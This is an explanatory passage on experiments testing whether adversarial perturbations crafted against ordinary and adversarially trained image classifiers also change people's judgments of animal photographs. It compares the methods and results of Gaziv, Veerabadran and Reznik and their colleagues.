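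The largest perturbations in the main comparison had an L2 length of 30, a root-mean-square change of about 20 grey levels. This is five times what the usual ImageNet budget allows, but less than a quarter of the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs. Perturbations of this length from the ordinary network had almost no effect on people. Those from the network trained at a budget of 3 stopped people from naming the original animal about 90% of the time. When the attack aimed at a particular animal, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing. Blending in part of a real photograph of the target animal, with a change of up to the same length, had no such effect.

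Gaziv and colleagues chose the limit of 30 because people still recognise objects under random noise of that length. But people, like networks, can be robust to random noise even when a category boundary is nearby, so human categories can be much closer together than tests with noise suggest.

The perturbation in these images has added visible features of another animal, so the person's label changes along with the network's. The images are therefore not adversarial examples in the usual sense. The experiment shows that robust networks have learned some of the features people use, but it does not show how much of an ordinary network's perturbation consists of such features.

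Differences in method probably explain why the ordinary network failed while Veerabadran and colleagues found an effect with perturbations whose largest root-mean-square size was similar, at most 16 grey levels. Veerabadran and colleagues attacked several networks at once and asked people to compare two versions of one photograph, a task that can detect a bias of a few percentage points. Gaziv and colleagues attacked one network and asked what a single image showed. Human and machine sensitivity therefore partly overlap, and how much of the overlap an experiment detects depends on which networks it attacks and what it asks people.

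The overlap is incomplete even for robust networks. To make as many errors as a similarly trained network, people typically needed perturbations about twice as long. Adversarial training with larger budgets didn't steadily improve the match, since perturbations from the network trained at a budget of 10 affected people less than those from the network trained at 3. Reznik and colleagues likewise found no sign that more robust networks agree better with people.
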